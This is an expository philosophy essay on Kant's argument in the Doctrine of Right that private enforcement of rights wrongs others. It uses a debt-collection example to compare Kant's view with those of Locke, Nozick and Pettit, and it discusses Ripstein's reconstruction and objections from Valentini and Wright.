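# Kant's argument that enforcing rights on one's own authority wrongs others

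## A fair act of enforcement that may still be wrong

In *The Science of Right* (1797), now usually called the *Doctrine of Right* in English, Immanuel Kant set out a theory of when one person may force another to do something. The theory includes an argument against private enforcement, which means using force to uphold a right, one's own or someone else's, without public authorization. Kant thought there would be something wrong with private enforcement even if the enforcers avoided the faults usually held against them, which are getting the facts wrong, favouring their friends and going too far. Philosophers of law and politics have returned to the argument in recent decades, largely because it offers an account of why a state may do things to people that no private person may do.

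Ben borrowed 500 euros from Anna. The loan is due and he has the money, but he will not pay. Clara, whom nobody has appointed to enforce debts, takes exactly 500 euros from Ben and gives it to Anna. She does not hurt him and keeps nothing for herself. Anna has been asking for her money for months and is glad of the help. Clara is right about the debt, so everyone ends up with what is theirs. Has she wronged Ben?

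Suppose first that there are no courts, police or legislature, so Anna has nobody to appeal to and Ben will keep the money unless someone like Clara steps in. Then suppose that the three live in a town with a working court, which would have ordered Ben to pay the same 500 euros, but Clara did not wait for it. Many people will feel that Clara helped a neighbour in the first case and overstepped in the second. The reason is not obvious, since Ben ends up 500 euros poorer and free of his debt in both.

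Ben also cannot complain about the money, so any complaint he has must be about Clara. Arthur Ripstein, in *Authority and Coercion* (2004), an article on Kant's theory of force, points out that a person who has to hand over a wrongful gain suffers no new loss, because the proper comparison is with a world where he never had it.

### Locke's answer

A century before Kant, the English philosopher John Locke considered a very similar case, and his conclusion supports Clara. *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) begins with people who have no government over them. They are free and equal, and they live under a law of nature, which anyone can learn by reasoning, that nobody ought to harm another in life, health, liberty or possessions. Locke argues that this law would be futile if nobody had the power to enforce it. Since no one in this condition has more authority than anyone else, if one person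 may enforce the law, everyone may, and so its execution is "put into every man's hands".

Locke holds that anyone may punish an offender, to restrain him and deter others. But the right to reparation belongs to the person who suffered the loss, and only that person can waive it; even a magistrate cannot let Ben off what he owes Anna. Locke adds that other people who think the claim is just may help the injured party recover enough to make good the loss. Clara does this, so long as Anna wants her money back. The force she uses is also proportionate, as Locke requires of private force. For Locke, the debt can exist without a court to recognise it, since he held that the bargains of two men on a desert island bind them.

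He expected readers to find the doctrine strange, and he defended it with a challenge. States punish foreigners for crimes committed on their territory, though these foreigners never accepted the local legislature and its announcements are not addressed to them. The challenge was to say where the state gets the right to punish them, if not from a power that every person already has over every offender. Anyone who denies that private persons may enforce the law of nature must explain in some other way how a state staffed by ordinary people got a power that none of them had. Ripstein accepts this burden on Kant's behalf, and opens *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, the sixth chapter of his book *Force and Freedom* (2009), with the same question.

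Locke thinks everyone may already enforce the law of nature, but that government is useful because private enforcement tends to go badly. Helga Varden, in *Leaving the State of Nature*, traces the trouble to three sources. The law of nature is unwritten, so people are often ignorant of what it requires. They are biased when they judge their own cases. They also differ in strength, so a just claim may fail because the person who holds it is weak. Government remedies these problems, so it is prudent to set one up. On Varden's reading, though, Locke does not think anyone has a duty of justice to do so, and people who prefer to stay outside government are unwise but wrong nobody.

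Clara's case has none of these problems. Nobody disputes what Ben owes, Clara has no stake in the matter, and she is strong enough to get the money. So where no courts exist, Locke has no ground for saying that she wrongs Ben by making him pay. Where courts do exist, his ground is consent. The members of a political society have entrusted enforcement to a public authority, and Clara, if she is a member, has broken that agreement.

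Kant held that being right about the debt does not give Clara authority over Ben. In his view, when she forces him to pay on her own judgment, she subjects him to her private will, and one private person's will cannot be law for another. People who cannot avoid dealing with each other therefore have a duty, and not just a good reason, to live under public law that is made, applied and enforced in the name of all.

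### Kant's terms

Kant thought that Ben should pay and that it was perfectly proper to force him to, so he was not objecting to force in general. Explaining why he still objected to Clara requires some of his vocabulary.

"Right" translates the German *Recht*, which covers law and justice as well as the rights that people hold, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* notes. For Kant, right is the enforceable part of morality. It governs how people's outward actions affect one another, not their motives. If Ben repays Anna's loan grudgingly, he has done all that right requires. Gratitude would be a matter of virtue, and nobody may force him to feel it. The basic test is whether an action can coexist with everyone else's freedom under a universal law, meaning limits that bind everybody in the same way.

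From this Kant infers that every right is a title to coerce those who violate it. A wrongful act hinders freedom that someone else has under a universal law. Force that stops the act hinders the hindrance, and so it is consistent with that freedom. Kant's example is a debt. He writes that a creditor's right to payment means that the creditor can make the debtor pay, not just that he can bring the debtor to see that reason obliges him to pay.

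Ripstein stresses that this is a right to compel payment, not to punish non-payment. In his example, you walk off with my coat, honestly believing it to be yours. I may take it back even if you persist in the mistake, because it is my coat, not because doing so would make you or anyone else more careful in future. Similarly, Clara takes only the amount Ben owes, without fining him or trying to teach him a lesson.

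But this seems to make things worse for Kant. If Anna's right is a title to coerce, and Clara coerces Ben only as far as that title reaches, it is hard to see what Kant can object to. The passage about the creditor, though, comes in Kant's introduction, before he discusses the difference that public institutions make. It establishes that force can be consistent with Ben's freedom, but not who may use that force or under what conditions, which is what Kant and Locke disagree about.

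What follows relies heavily on two distinctions. The first is between innate and acquired right. Each person has exactly one right by birth, which is freedom, meaning independence from other people's choice so far as it is compatible with the same independence for everyone else. This right covers one's own body. Every other right is acquired, meaning that some act has to bring it about. Kant explains the boundary with an apple. If you wrench an apple from my hand, you wrong me in my person, whether or not the apple is mine. I have an acquired right to it only if I can still call it mine after I have put it down and walked away. Anna's claim on Ben is also an acquired right, since it came about through their agreement, and it entitles her to an act of his, namely paying.

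How Clara takes the money therefore matters. If she prises the notes out of Ben's fist, she interferes with his body, but if she takes them from a kitchen drawer while he is out, she interferes only with his property. On Ripstein's reading in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, Kant allows people without a state to repel attacks on their own bodies, but not to use force to recover property or collect on contracts. On this reading, Anna could have fought off a mugger, but she could not have used force to collect a debt.

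Kant also distinguishes private right from public right. Private right consists of the principles that govern dealings between persons, and it holds even if no legislator has announced it. Public right consists of laws that do need to be announced. Kant says that people owe one another the same duties under both, and that public law changes only the form in which they live together. So the court in the second version of the story does not create Ben's debt. Without public law, however, Anna's claim is only provisional, which means that no one can enforce it against others until there is public law.

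People who have claims against each other but no public lawmaker, enforcer or judge are in a state of nature. They may still have a good deal of social life, such as the marriages and households Kant mentions. Kant contrasts the state of nature with the civil condition, not with society. In the civil condition, which Ripstein also calls the "rightful condition", public institutions make, enforce and apply law in everyone's name. The state of nature need not be violent or full of injustice, but it lacks a judge with the authority to decide when two people disagree about their rights.

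Kant's state of nature is a model. He says of it, "if it ever existed", and his argument doesn't depend on whether it did. Here too he differs from Locke, who thought that real people stood in a state of nature in his own day, among them the rulers of independent countries, and a Swiss and an Indian striking a bargain in the American woods. Kant imagines people without public law, however decent they may be, and asks what would still be wrong between them. His answer begins from the fact that even well-disposed people would each do "what seems good and right in his own eyes". The first version of Clara's story is a model of the same kind, so it is no objection that lenders and borrowers have nearly always had some chief or elder to go to. Varden argues that no actual society is ever perfectly a civil condition, and that a country with functioning public law can still contain pockets where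 people cannot get justice.

### The argument in Kant's texts and its revival

Kant published the *Doctrine of Right* as a separate book in February 1797. It then became the first half of his *Metaphysics of Morals*, followed by the *Doctrine of Virtue*. William Hastie's 1887 translation, titled *The Philosophy of Law*, uses "civil state" for "civil condition" and "provisory" for "provisional".

Kant argues against private enforcement in two places. In section 8 he contends that a single person's will cannot serve as a compulsory law for everyone about external possessions, and that only a common will backed by power can. In section 9 he concedes that people may hold things provisionally until such a will exists. He then turns to the details of property, contract and the household, and returns to the argument in sections 41 to 44, where he moves from private to public right. In section 42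 he commands people to leave the state of nature, and in section 44 he claims that the need for public law does not depend on people being badly disposed.

Kant had not always thought so. *Three Defects in the State of Nature* cites a student's transcript of his earlier lectures on natural right, in which he says that a civil condition would be unnecessary if people could be counted on to be just and to have the same insight into right. This is much closer to Locke's view that government is a remedy for human failings. Ripstein takes the 1797 book, rather than the lectures, to be Kant's considered view. A defender of the argument has to do the same, because the view in the lectures gives little reason to object to Clara, who is just and correctly understands what Ben owes.

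For almost two centuries scholars paid the *Doctrine of Right* little attention. Varden finds the kind of reading that now dominates discussion of this argument in work by Julius Ebbinghaus from 1953 and Thomas Pogge from 1988. She credits what she calls the Toronto school, above all Ernest Weinrib and Ripstein, with developing it. Ripstein's 2004 article contrasts Kant with a tradition that Ripstein traces to John Stuart Mill. Writers in that tradition first ask what the state may demand of people, and only then whether it may back the demand with penalties. On Ripstein's reading, Kant first asks how private persons may force one another to behave, and derives the state's authority from the answer.

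Ripstein's reconstruction has changed. In the article he finds two problems with a world that lacks public law: people will apply the same principles differently, and they have no assurance of one another's restraint. In *Force and Freedom* he adds a third, about how one person's act of acquiring something can bind everybody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Ripstein's interpretation influential, but also presents the view of Luigi Caranti, who grounds the innate right in something more basic than independence, the human capacity to set ends freely. Scholars also disagree about whether Kant's theory of right follows from the categorical imperative, his supreme principle of morality, or stands on its own. Clara's case does not require settling either question, since on all these readings Ben has a right not to be subject to her choice.

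## Private judgment and the independence of others

Kant never listed the premises of his objection to people like Clara. They lie scattered across the *Doctrine of Right*, and later readers have had to assemble them. Put together, they come to something like this:

1. Each person has a right to independence, meaning a right not to be subject to another person's choice, so far as everyone else can have the same.
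2. Coercion is consistent with a person's independence only under a law that binds everyone alike.
3. A private enforcer can act only on "what seems good and right" to her.
4. One person's judgment is no law for anyone else.

If all four premises are true, private enforcement subjects its target to a private will. None of them depends on what the enforcer wants or whether she has her facts right, so the conclusion applies to careful, honest Clara as well as to a gangster collecting protection money.

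The first premise concerns who has the standing to decide, not whether the decision does harm. In his 2004 article, Ripstein gives the example of a slave with a benevolent master. The slave may have plenty of options, but he is unfree because whatever he chooses remains at his master's discretion. In another of Ripstein's examples, a dentist secretly fluoridates the teeth of a campaigner against fluoridation. Ava Thomas Wright notes in *Kantian Freedom as "Purposiveness"* (2022) that the dentist does no apparent harm and arguably some good. The dentist has still decided something that was for the patient to decide. Likewise, Clara did not leave Ben worse off than he ought to be, but he needs to show only that she decided something about him that was not hers to decide.

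Kant claims that force may hinder a hindrance to freedom, and the second premise adds that the force must fit within limits that bind all parties in the same way. Suppose Clara may collect from Ben by force whenever she concludes that he owes her money. Then Ben may do the same to Clara whenever he concludes that she owes him, and each may resist if they decide the other's claim is mistaken. Ripstein argues in *Three Defects in the State of Nature* that if I may coerce you and you may rightfully resist me, neither of us has a right in the strict sense.

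The third premise holds even if Clara is conscientious rather than selfish. She can read the loan agreement, question the neighbours and give Ben a hearing, but she still decides when she has heard enough, whether his excuse is any good and when to act. Asking a friend to arbitrate doesn't change this, because she picks the friend and decides whether to abide by the answer. A committee of twelve villagers couldn't bind Ben either, because it is still a private association. Ripstein holds that such an association can have only the powers that its members transfer to it, and none of the twelve had the power to bind Ben.

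The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which Kant states more narrowly than the argument requires. When he denies in section 8 that one person's will can be a law for others, he is discussing only how my taking a field could oblige you to keep off it. Ripstein extends the point to enforcing rights and to applying rules to cases, and concludes that "Unilateral judgment cannot be a law for another person." The extension is reasonable, since in each of these situations one person's decision is supposed to settle what another must put up with, but critics of the argument are right to question it.

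Under the fourth premise, the 500 euros Ben owes Anna do not oblige him to give way to Clara. If he bolts the kitchen door when he sees her coming, he is still in default. But on Ripstein's reading he does Clara no wrong where there is no public law, because any attempt to enforce an acquired right there is one-sided force that others may resist. People may still fend off a mugger, since they need no authorization to keep others away from their own bodies.

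### Good people without public law

Kant insists that none of this depends on people being wicked. In section 44 he writes that we do not learn the need for public law from experience of human violence. However well disposed people are, they can never be secure against violence from one another without public law, because each has a right to do what seems right and good to him without depending on anyone else's opinion. This right matters for the third premise because, in a world without courts, Ben has it as much as Clara does, however good they both are.

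Suppose Ben won't pay because he honestly believes that he settled the debt by mending Anna's roof, while Clara just as honestly believes that he mended it as a favour. Neither is greedy. If Clara takes the money, her view prevails because she acted on it, and if Ben stops her from taking it, his view prevails for the same sort of reason. Ripstein grants that right-loving people might get into fewer disputes than others. He adds that how often people fight is contingent, and that Kant's contrast is between resolving disputes by law and by force.

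In the notes to *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, Ripstein cites Kant's remark about "good and right-loving" people once to 6:312 and once to 6:307 (volume and page of the standard German edition). The first reference is correct, since the remark is in section 44, on that page, but the second is a slip. The *Verzeichnis der Parallelen zwischen dem Naturrecht Feyerabend und Teil II des Gemeinspruchs*, a German table of parallel passages in Kant, confirms that 6:307 falls in section 42, in a passage on why nobody has to respect another's possessions without security that the other will do the same. That passage ends with a Latin maxim that presumes everyone bad until he has given security, so anyone who looked there for the remark about good people would find what seems to be its opposite.

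Kant held something close to the opposite view in his earlier lectures on natural right, which he gave in 1784 while finishing the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*. One student transcript survives, published in a critical edition as Kant's *Naturrecht Feyerabend* (2024). At 27:1381 he tells his students that by nature nobody is obliged to enter civil society with anyone else. Each may demand that the others leave the state of nature only because people lack equal insight and good will. In a private note, printed beside the lectures in the table of parallels, Kant similarly writes that nobody has to enter a civil union with a person he can be certain will not injure him. Since there is no such certainty, he argues, people who deal with each other must give up either their dealings or the state of nature.

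Kant's position in the 1784 lectures is closer to his 1797 position than it may appear. In the lectures he also calls the duty to enter the civil state conditional and not absolute, while in his 1793 essay on theory and practice he calls it an "unconditional and first duty". But he kept the condition he names in the lectures, that people have dealings with one another. In the 1793 essay the duty falls on people who cannot help affecting one another, and the *Doctrine of Right* has the same restriction. Kant dropped a second condition, that people be ignorant or ill disposed, so a population of Claras, all perceptive and fair, could have done without a state on his 1784 view but not on his 1797 view.

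Mike L. Gregory gives a reason to doubt that the lectures were ever simply Lockean. Kant taught from a textbook by the jurist Gottfried Achenwall, for whom natural law ultimately rested on God as sovereign. Gregory argues that in the lectures Kant replaced God with the "will of society" and so already made the state necessary for rights to be possible at all. If he is right, the lectures contain a tension, because even good people need a state if rights are impossible without one. A single set of student notes can hardly show whether Kant saw this tension. It may be safer to say that in the 1797 text he settled a question he had left open than that he changed his mind.

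Interpreters still disagree about why Kant thinks a state is necessary. *Kant's Hylomorphic Formulation of Right and the Necessity of the State* (2022) divides their readings into weak and strong. On weak readings, which it attributes to Paul Guyer, Reinhard Brandt, and B. Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka, people can acquire property rightfully without a state, although their claims are not yet fully legitimate. The state is necessary only because circumstances make that property hard to keep. On strong readings, such as those of Katrin Flikschuh and Alan Brudner, property claims do not bind anyone until there is public authority. The article itself derives the need for a state from the concept of right as such. It treats innate right as the major premise of a syllogism, private right as the minor premise, and public right as the conclusion.

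The case against Clara depends on either a strong reading of Kant or the article's own reading. The weak reading relies on circumstances that are absent from her example, since everyone agrees what Ben owes and she is able to collect it. On that reading, almost no objection to her would remain, and Kant's position would be hard to distinguish from Locke's.

### Bias, unreliable methods and unchecked power

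Other philosophers object to private enforcement for reasons that sound like Kant's, but the differences show when the enforcer becomes more competent or fair. Locke's worry that people are partial when they judge their own cases loses its force once the judge is impartial. Two more recent objections are harder to answer in this way.

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), starts from Locke's state of nature and imagines people buying protection from private agencies, one of which comes to dominate its territory. A few "independents" still want to enforce their rights themselves. Nozick asks whether the agency may stop them, and his answer depends on the methods they use. He holds that if an act would violate someone's rights unless a certain condition held, no one may do it without knowing that the condition holds. Clara may take Ben's money only if he owes it to her, so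 she may not take it on a hunch that he does. If she uses an unreliable method that happens to give the right answer, then on this principle she does not violate Ben's rights, but she still does something impermissible. Nozick leaves open whether people also have procedural rights, which would entitle them to a reliable and fair method. Either way, he thinks, they may resist unreliable or unfair procedures used against them, and their agency may, on their behalf, forbid such procedures and any whose reliability it has had no chance to assess.

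Nozick adds that the ban disadvantages independents such as Clara, since they can no longer defend their own claims against the agency's clients. The agency therefore owes them compensation, and the cheapest way to pay it will often be to protect them as well. This is one of the clearest differences from Kant, who holds that nobody owes Clara anything when the agency stops her, because she never had the authority to collect from Ben.

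Philip Pettit's objection is about power. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines domination as the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that another person is in a position to make. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he says that one agent dominates another in a choice to the extent that the first has a power of interfering in it that the second does not control. Clara dominates Ben if she could walk into his kitchen whenever she chose and nothing under his control would stop her, even if she never takes anything.

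Pettit's account resembles Kant's, and Ripstein describes it as a related idea of freedom as independence. Laura Valentini's *Kant, Ripstein, and the Circle of Freedom* treats the two together. She explains that a kind master leaves his slave alone in the actual world but does not in many nearby possible worlds, which is enough to make the slave unfree.

Pettit and Kant nevertheless disagree about what the wrong is. If Clara is very strong but never goes near Ben's money, Pettit will say that she dominates him. For Kant, her strength by itself wrongs nobody, though the two of them ought to be living under public law. Suppose instead that Clara is frail and has one chance in her life to take the notes from the drawer. If she takes them and leaves the country for good, she dominates Ben only slightly and briefly, but she fully imposes her judgment on him.

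Domination also comes in degrees, so one can reduce it by adding checks. Ripstein draws this contrast when he discusses the separation of powers, which Pettit defends as a way to reduce the risk of arbitrary power. On Ripstein's reading of Kant, one has to show that anyone has the authority to use a power at all before asking how to keep it under control. (Whether states dominate people too is a separate difficulty, and one for Kant as well as for Pettit.)

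The table gives each view's verdict on Clara where there are no courts. "Known" means known to Ben and everyone else concerned, Clara included.

| View | Clara is biased | Clara is accurate, but nobody knows it | Clara is known never to err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locke | She may enforce the debt, but wrongs Ben if she takes more than he owes. Her bias is a reason to set up courts. | No wrong to Ben | No wrong to Ben |
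| Nozick | She may not collect, and violates Ben's rights if she takes more than he owes. Others may stop her. | She may not collect, though she violates no right of Ben's if he really owes the money. Others may stop her, but must compensate her if the ban disadvantages her. | No wrong to Ben |
| Pettit | She dominates Ben, and is likely to use her power badly. | She dominates Ben. | She dominates Ben, unless something other than her own will holds her to the right answer. |
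| Kant (1797) | She subjects Ben to her private will, and may take what is not due. | She subjects Ben to her private will. | She subjects Ben to her private will. |

The views differ most in the last column. Nozick's objection disappears once Clara's record is beyond doubt, which fits Kant's 1784 view that people with equal insight and good will could manage without a state. Kant's 1797 view implies that Clara would still lack authority over Ben even if she never made a mistake and everyone knew it. Many readers will find this hard to accept.

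### If Clara applies the true standard

One could object on Clara's behalf that the debt, not her will, binds Ben. He owes 500 euros whatever she thinks, and would still owe 500 if she wanted the sum to be 600. She has merely judged the debt correctly. So the fourth premise may be true and yet have no bearing on her, because she is applying a law that already binds them both rather than offering her own judgment as a law.

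Kant thinks that private right holds without a legislator, so he cannot answer that there is no such law. Ripstein insists that contracts and duties of care have objective standards, and that a contract means what a reasonable person would take it to mean, whatever either party thinks. He appeals to independence, since your rights would depend on my judgment if my obligations to you reached only as far as I believed they did.

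Nobody in this dispute doubts the amount, so it does not help to reply that the standard often gives no single answer until somebody with authority applies it. That reply may hold in many other disputes.

A better reply is that the standard doesn't settle everything Clara decides. It fixes what Ben owes Anna, but leaves open who may make him pay. Clara chooses to pursue this debt rather than the one next door, decides how long to give Ben, and goes to the drawer rather than the savings in the attic. If two men owe Anna the same amount and Clara calls on Ben because he lives nearer, Ben is 500 euros poorer today because of her choice. The thermometer comparison fails for the same reason, since someone who reads a thermometer doesn't then adjust the heating in another person's house.

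Locke could answer the objection by adding a rule to the law of nature that anyone who is right about an overdue debt may collect it, in a proportionate way, if the creditor wants the money. This rule is general and binds Clara and Ben alike, so it appears to satisfy the second premise.

The rule is less clear about what Ben must do when Clara knocks. He must let her in if she is right but may keep her out if she is wrong, and each has only their own view of which it is. When their views differ, both can follow the rule in good faith and end up struggling in the doorway. Although they accept the same rule, it leaves each of them to act on private judgment. By contrast, as Ripstein points out, the highest court's decision is final because the court has public authorization to decide for everyone, not because it cannot make a mistake. If authority depended on being right, a mistaken judge would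 have none, and a losing party who thought the judge mistaken would have no reason to comply.

This reply is strong wherever the parties might disagree. It is weaker when Ben knows and admits that he owes the money, because then they both reach the same answer under the rule. Ripstein calls such agreement "mere coincidence" from the standpoint of right. Ben may change his mind tomorrow, and Clara would not then think she had to stop, so she claims a power that would outlast their agreement. It is much less clear that she wrongs him while they both see that she is right. The premises about private judgment do not settle the case of an undisputed debt by themselves, so a defender of Kant needs a different argument, that nobody may force a person to respect other people's claims without assurance that they will respect his.

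### Whether independence presupposes the rights it is meant to ground

Valentini's objection goes to the first premise. Ripstein wants the right to independence to ground every other right a person has, and Valentini argues that he can't explain what independence is without assuming some of those other rights. She sets out the problem in five steps:

1. The right to freedom grounds all other rights.
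2. It is a right to be one's own master, independent of the will of others.
3. Being independent means being able to use one's own means for one's own purposes, robustly unhindered by others.
4. One's own means and purposes are those one has a right to.
5. So the right to freedom is a right to use the means, and pursue the purposes, that one has a right to.

The fourth step is hard to avoid. When the police stop a thief, they prevent him from using his hands and his crowbar for his own purposes, but nobody thinks they have violated his freedom in the sense that matters to Kant. That must be because he had no right to do what he was doing. Valentini finds the same hidden reliance on rights in one of Ripstein's commercial examples, in which Sam opens a shop next to John's and sells similar goods for less. Ripstein holds that John has lost customers but no independence. Valentini replies that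 this is true only if free markets settle what people are entitled to, and John Rawls, for one, thought that market results sometimes need correcting.

She then distinguishes a moralized idea of freedom, on which I am free if I can use what I have a right to, from a non-moralized one, on which I am free if I can use what I happen to have. It seems to her that Ripstein moves between the two. His claim that force used to free a victim coerces the kidnapper makes sense only on the non-moralized idea. But that idea can't be the basis of a theory of justice, because it would protect whatever people happen to hold, and because people's purposes conflict.

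Neither idea of independence clearly explains why Clara wrongs Ben but a court officer who took the same sum would not. On the moralized idea, Ben has no right to withhold 500 euros, so it is unclear how Clara violates his independence by taking exactly that much. On the non-moralized idea, she does restrict him, but so would the officer.

The Kantian can reply that Anna has a right that Ben pay her, but she doesn't own the particular notes in his kitchen drawer, which are his until he hands them over. So even on the moralized idea, Clara takes control of something that is Ben's, although he has a duty to part with an equal sum. This answer has limits. If Ben were keeping Anna's own bicycle in his shed, Clara could fetch it without touching anything of his except the shed door. And where there is no public law, Ben's title to the notes is only provisional.

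The general charge of circularity needs a different reply, and the best one concedes part of the charge. At least one right, the right to one's own body, does not have to follow from any other. A person whose body was available for anyone's use could not have other things as her own, so there would be nobody for the idea of independence to apply to. Wright, who presses a version of the same charge and credits Kyla Ebels-Duggan with developing it more fully, accepts that this starting point may partly limit the circularity. Beyond the body, the right to independence works better as a test than as a source of entitlements. It rules out letting some people simply decide for the rest whether John should have protection from cheap competitors, but it doesn't determine the answer.

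That is a more modest claim than Ripstein's. He attributes to Kant an "extreme demand for unity", on which every right has to derive from the innate one, and if Valentini is right, that demand cannot be met. The argument against Clara doesn't require such unity, only the claim that nobody's entitlements may depend on another private person's say-so. One can understand that claim before knowing what anyone's entitlements are.

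Valentini also thinks the moralized idea of freedom gives the wrong results in ordinary cases. On this view, a man whom a court justly sends to prison loses no freedom. Kantians can reply that by "freedom" they mean a standing among persons, and that they don't deny the prisoner has fewer options than before. This answers the charge of absurdity, though Kantians thereby concede that they are using the word in an unusual way.

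Valentini's remedy is to treat the right as a right to a certain amount of freedom, and to use separate principles to determine how much each person should have. A defender of Kant has reason to hesitate here, because if Ben's share of freedom is what matters, and Clara leaves him exactly the share he is due, most of his complaint disappears. He could still object that his share is not robust because it depends on Clara's continuing restraint, but that is Pettit's complaint about her power rather than Kant's complaint about her authority.

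### Whether "purposiveness" captures the wrong

Ripstein explains independence as "purposiveness", a person's capacity to choose which ends to pursue with her means. He introduced the idea to answer the old objection that liberty does not limit itself, which he traces to Samuel Taylor Coleridge and also finds in H. L. A. Hart. If freedom means achieving one's purposes, people's freedoms constantly conflict, and a principle other than freedom is needed to settle the conflicts. Purposiveness is supposed to avoid this problem because each person can keep the power to choose her own ends while others keep theirs. Wright argues that the idea is both too narrow and too broad.

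Wright argues that Ripstein's account of independence is too narrow because it misses threats. Ripstein holds that people who threaten you choose your purposes for you. Wright replies that nobody can do that, citing Kant's remark that others can constrain me to actions that serve as means to an end, but never to have an end. If you point a pistol at me and tell me to dance, and I dance, my purpose is to stay alive. I chose that purpose myself, and a prouder person might have refused to dance. But you have narrowed my options in a way you had no right to. Wright thinks Ripstein cannot simply adopt this explanation, because Ripstein also holds that narrowing someone's options is not in itself a wrong.

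The appeal to purposiveness is too broad because it makes innocent acts wrongful. Ripstein's best-known example is the shopper who buys the last quart of milk in the store. On his account, the shopper only changes the world in which you choose and leaves your capacity to choose intact. But to choose an end, and not merely wish for it, you must think that you have the means to reach it or can acquire them. If you were going to buy milk there this evening and the shelf is now empty, you can no longer choose to do so, and the shopper has therefore interfered with your capacity to choose. Wright suggests that we think the purchase harmless because we assume you had no claim to that milk. If this were the only shop in your district with fresh food, you might well have one. So the appeal to purposiveness either makes the purchase wrongful or relies on a prior list of entitlements, and relying on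 such a list makes the argument circular again.

Wright's point about threats seems correct, but it barely weakens the case against Clara. Kant defines the innate right as independence from being constrained by another's choice, and that definition does not refer to who sets whose ends. When Clara takes the notes while Ben is out, she decides what happens to his money, even though she has not given him a new purpose.

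The milk example is more awkward for Ripstein, but the definition helps here too. The shopper leaves you with fewer things to do but claims no say over you, whereas Clara does claim a say over Ben, since she expects him to give way to her. *Law and Morality in Kant's Political Theory* (2025) offers a reading of Kant that makes this difference central. On that reading, Kant uses "external freedom" for both a capacity and a norm. The capacity is the power to direct one's choices at things outside the mind, and this is what shoppers and competitors get in the way of. The norm governs how one person's power of choice may bear on another's. The innate right belongs to the norm, and it protects people against obligations that others impose on them merely by choosing to, so far as everyone can have the same protection.

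This reading largely answers the milk example, because the shopper imposes no obligation on anyone. But it raises a new question about Clara, because Ben already owed the money before she got involved. If the innate right protects only against new obligations, a defender of Kant has to identify a new obligation that Clara tries to impose. The most likely candidate is her demand that Ben give the money to her now, because she has decided it is time. Ben's agreement with Anna obliged him to pay Anna and did not mention Clara.

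## Three defects of a world without public law

When nobody disputes what Ben owes, his best defence is that Clara wants him to respect Anna's claims without any assurance that anyone will respect his. Kant's text presents this thought alongside two others, one about how people come to own things and one about how rules apply to cases. In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, Ripstein separates them into three arguments. In each, he identifies a power that a system of rights requires but no private person has, and then a branch of government that can hold it. All three arguments concern acquired rights, not the right to one's own body.

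### Taking what nobody owns

Suppose Eva settles in a valley with no government, fences off a field that nobody owns, and declares it hers. David, who lives higher up, has always crossed that field to reach the river. He was never entitled to push Eva aside to get across, since that would interfere with her body. But now she says he must keep out even when she is away for the winter. He had no such duty before and has not agreed to it, so if he has it now, it is only because Eva decided to fence the field.

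Ripstein's argument about such cases has four steps:

1. It must be possible for people to own things. Otherwise they could not use things for their own purposes, or could do so only with everyone else's permission.
2. Someone who acquires an unowned thing puts everyone else under a new duty to leave it alone.
3. No private person can put others under a new duty just by choosing to.
4. So an act of acquisition binds others only if it exercises a power that everyone, including those others, has conferred.

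The opening step rules out the simplest solution, which is for Eva to get everybody's agreement first, because each person would then have a veto over what she could use. Locke suggests that she may take the field if she leaves "enough and as good" for others. Ripstein replies that this makes David's new duty easier to bear without explaining how Eva could impose it. The seventeenth-century jurists Hugo Grotius and Samuel Pufendorf appealed instead to an agreement by which people who held the earth in common allowed its division. But an agreement among David's ancestors would bind him only if they had authority over him, which would also need explaining.

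On Ripstein's reading, Kant's answer is a general rule, made in everyone's name, that lets anyone acquire unowned things in a certain way. Eva still acts on her own initiative and doesn't have to consult David, but she is now using a power that he also has and that he, as a member of the public, has helped to confer. Ripstein compares the rule to what H. L. A. Hart called power-conferring rules, such as those on wills and contracts, which let private persons change legal relations on a small scale, much as a legislature does on a large one.

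A legislature has to choose the details of the rule. An apple in someone's hand is obviously under their control, but it is much less clear whether controlling a field requires fencing it, ploughing it or walking its edge once a year. The legislature picks one of these and decides what counts as a sign that someone has taken the land. It may set some land aside as a nature reserve or make owners register their claims, but it may not forbid acquisition altogether, because the argument starts from the claim that people must be able to own things.

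The philosopher A. John Simmons, who defends a Lockean view of property, thinks there is nothing special here to explain. He points out that people impose duties on others by their own choice all the time. Someone makes a will, and everyone must respect its terms. A player occupies a public tennis court to practise her serve, and others must stay off it. An inventor rushes to patent her idea, and her rivals may no longer use it. A collector buys the rare stamp that others were saving up for. He doubts that Eva's fence is very different.

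Ripstein replies that most of these examples could not occur without public institutions. A will needs them because the dead man no longer owns his house and the heir has not yet accepted it, so on Kant's account a public body must hold it in the meantime. The tennis court belongs to the public, whose rules let the player use it for a game but not build a house on it. An inventor who registered her idea with her neighbour instead of the patent office would bind nobody. People could trade stamps without such institutions, but Ripstein argues that buying the stamp creates no new duty. The other collectors already had to leave it alone when the seller owned it. They lose only their hopes of getting it, and can still make the new owner an offer.

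This answers the examples, but a Lockean can make the same point without them. Perhaps everyone has always had a general duty to leave alone whatever someone else has properly taken, and Eva's fence only changes what that duty requires of David. Ripstein says something similar about movement. When I step onto a new spot, you have to walk around me, but I have only changed how your existing duty applies. He can reply that your duty follows from my right to my own body, whereas Eva's right to her body doesn't explain why David must stay off her field when she is away. The Lockean will say that reason explains it and that no legislature is necessary.

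According to Hanisch, in *Kant's Jurisprudence*, Sharon Byrd finds this view in Kant himself. On her reading, each act of taking land already expresses the united will of an original community of the earth, so people can bind one another by acquiring things before any state exists. Simmons's examples do not decide between Byrd and Ripstein. The stronger support for Ripstein comes from the details that a legislature has to choose. Even if reason requires some rule of acquisition, it does not settle whether a fence is enough, and Eva has no authority to decide that for David. But then the argument about acquisition relies partly on the argument about disputes, though Ripstein presents the two as independent.

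### Respecting others without assurance

Now suppose that David and Eva agree completely about who owns what. In section 8, Kant claims that they still have no duty to leave each other's things alone unless each is assured that everyone else will observe the same principle.

Ripstein derives this from two duties that Kant adapted from the Roman jurist Ulpian. One is the duty to wrong nobody. The other, which Kant calls rightful honour, is the duty not to let others treat you as a mere means. If Eva leaves David's tools alone but has no assurance that he will leave hers alone, he decides what happens to her tools, while she has given up any say over his. Rightful honour requires her not to accept this arrangement. Yet if the tools are really his, she would seem to wrong him by taking them. The two duties are compatible only in a condition that secures what belongs to each person.

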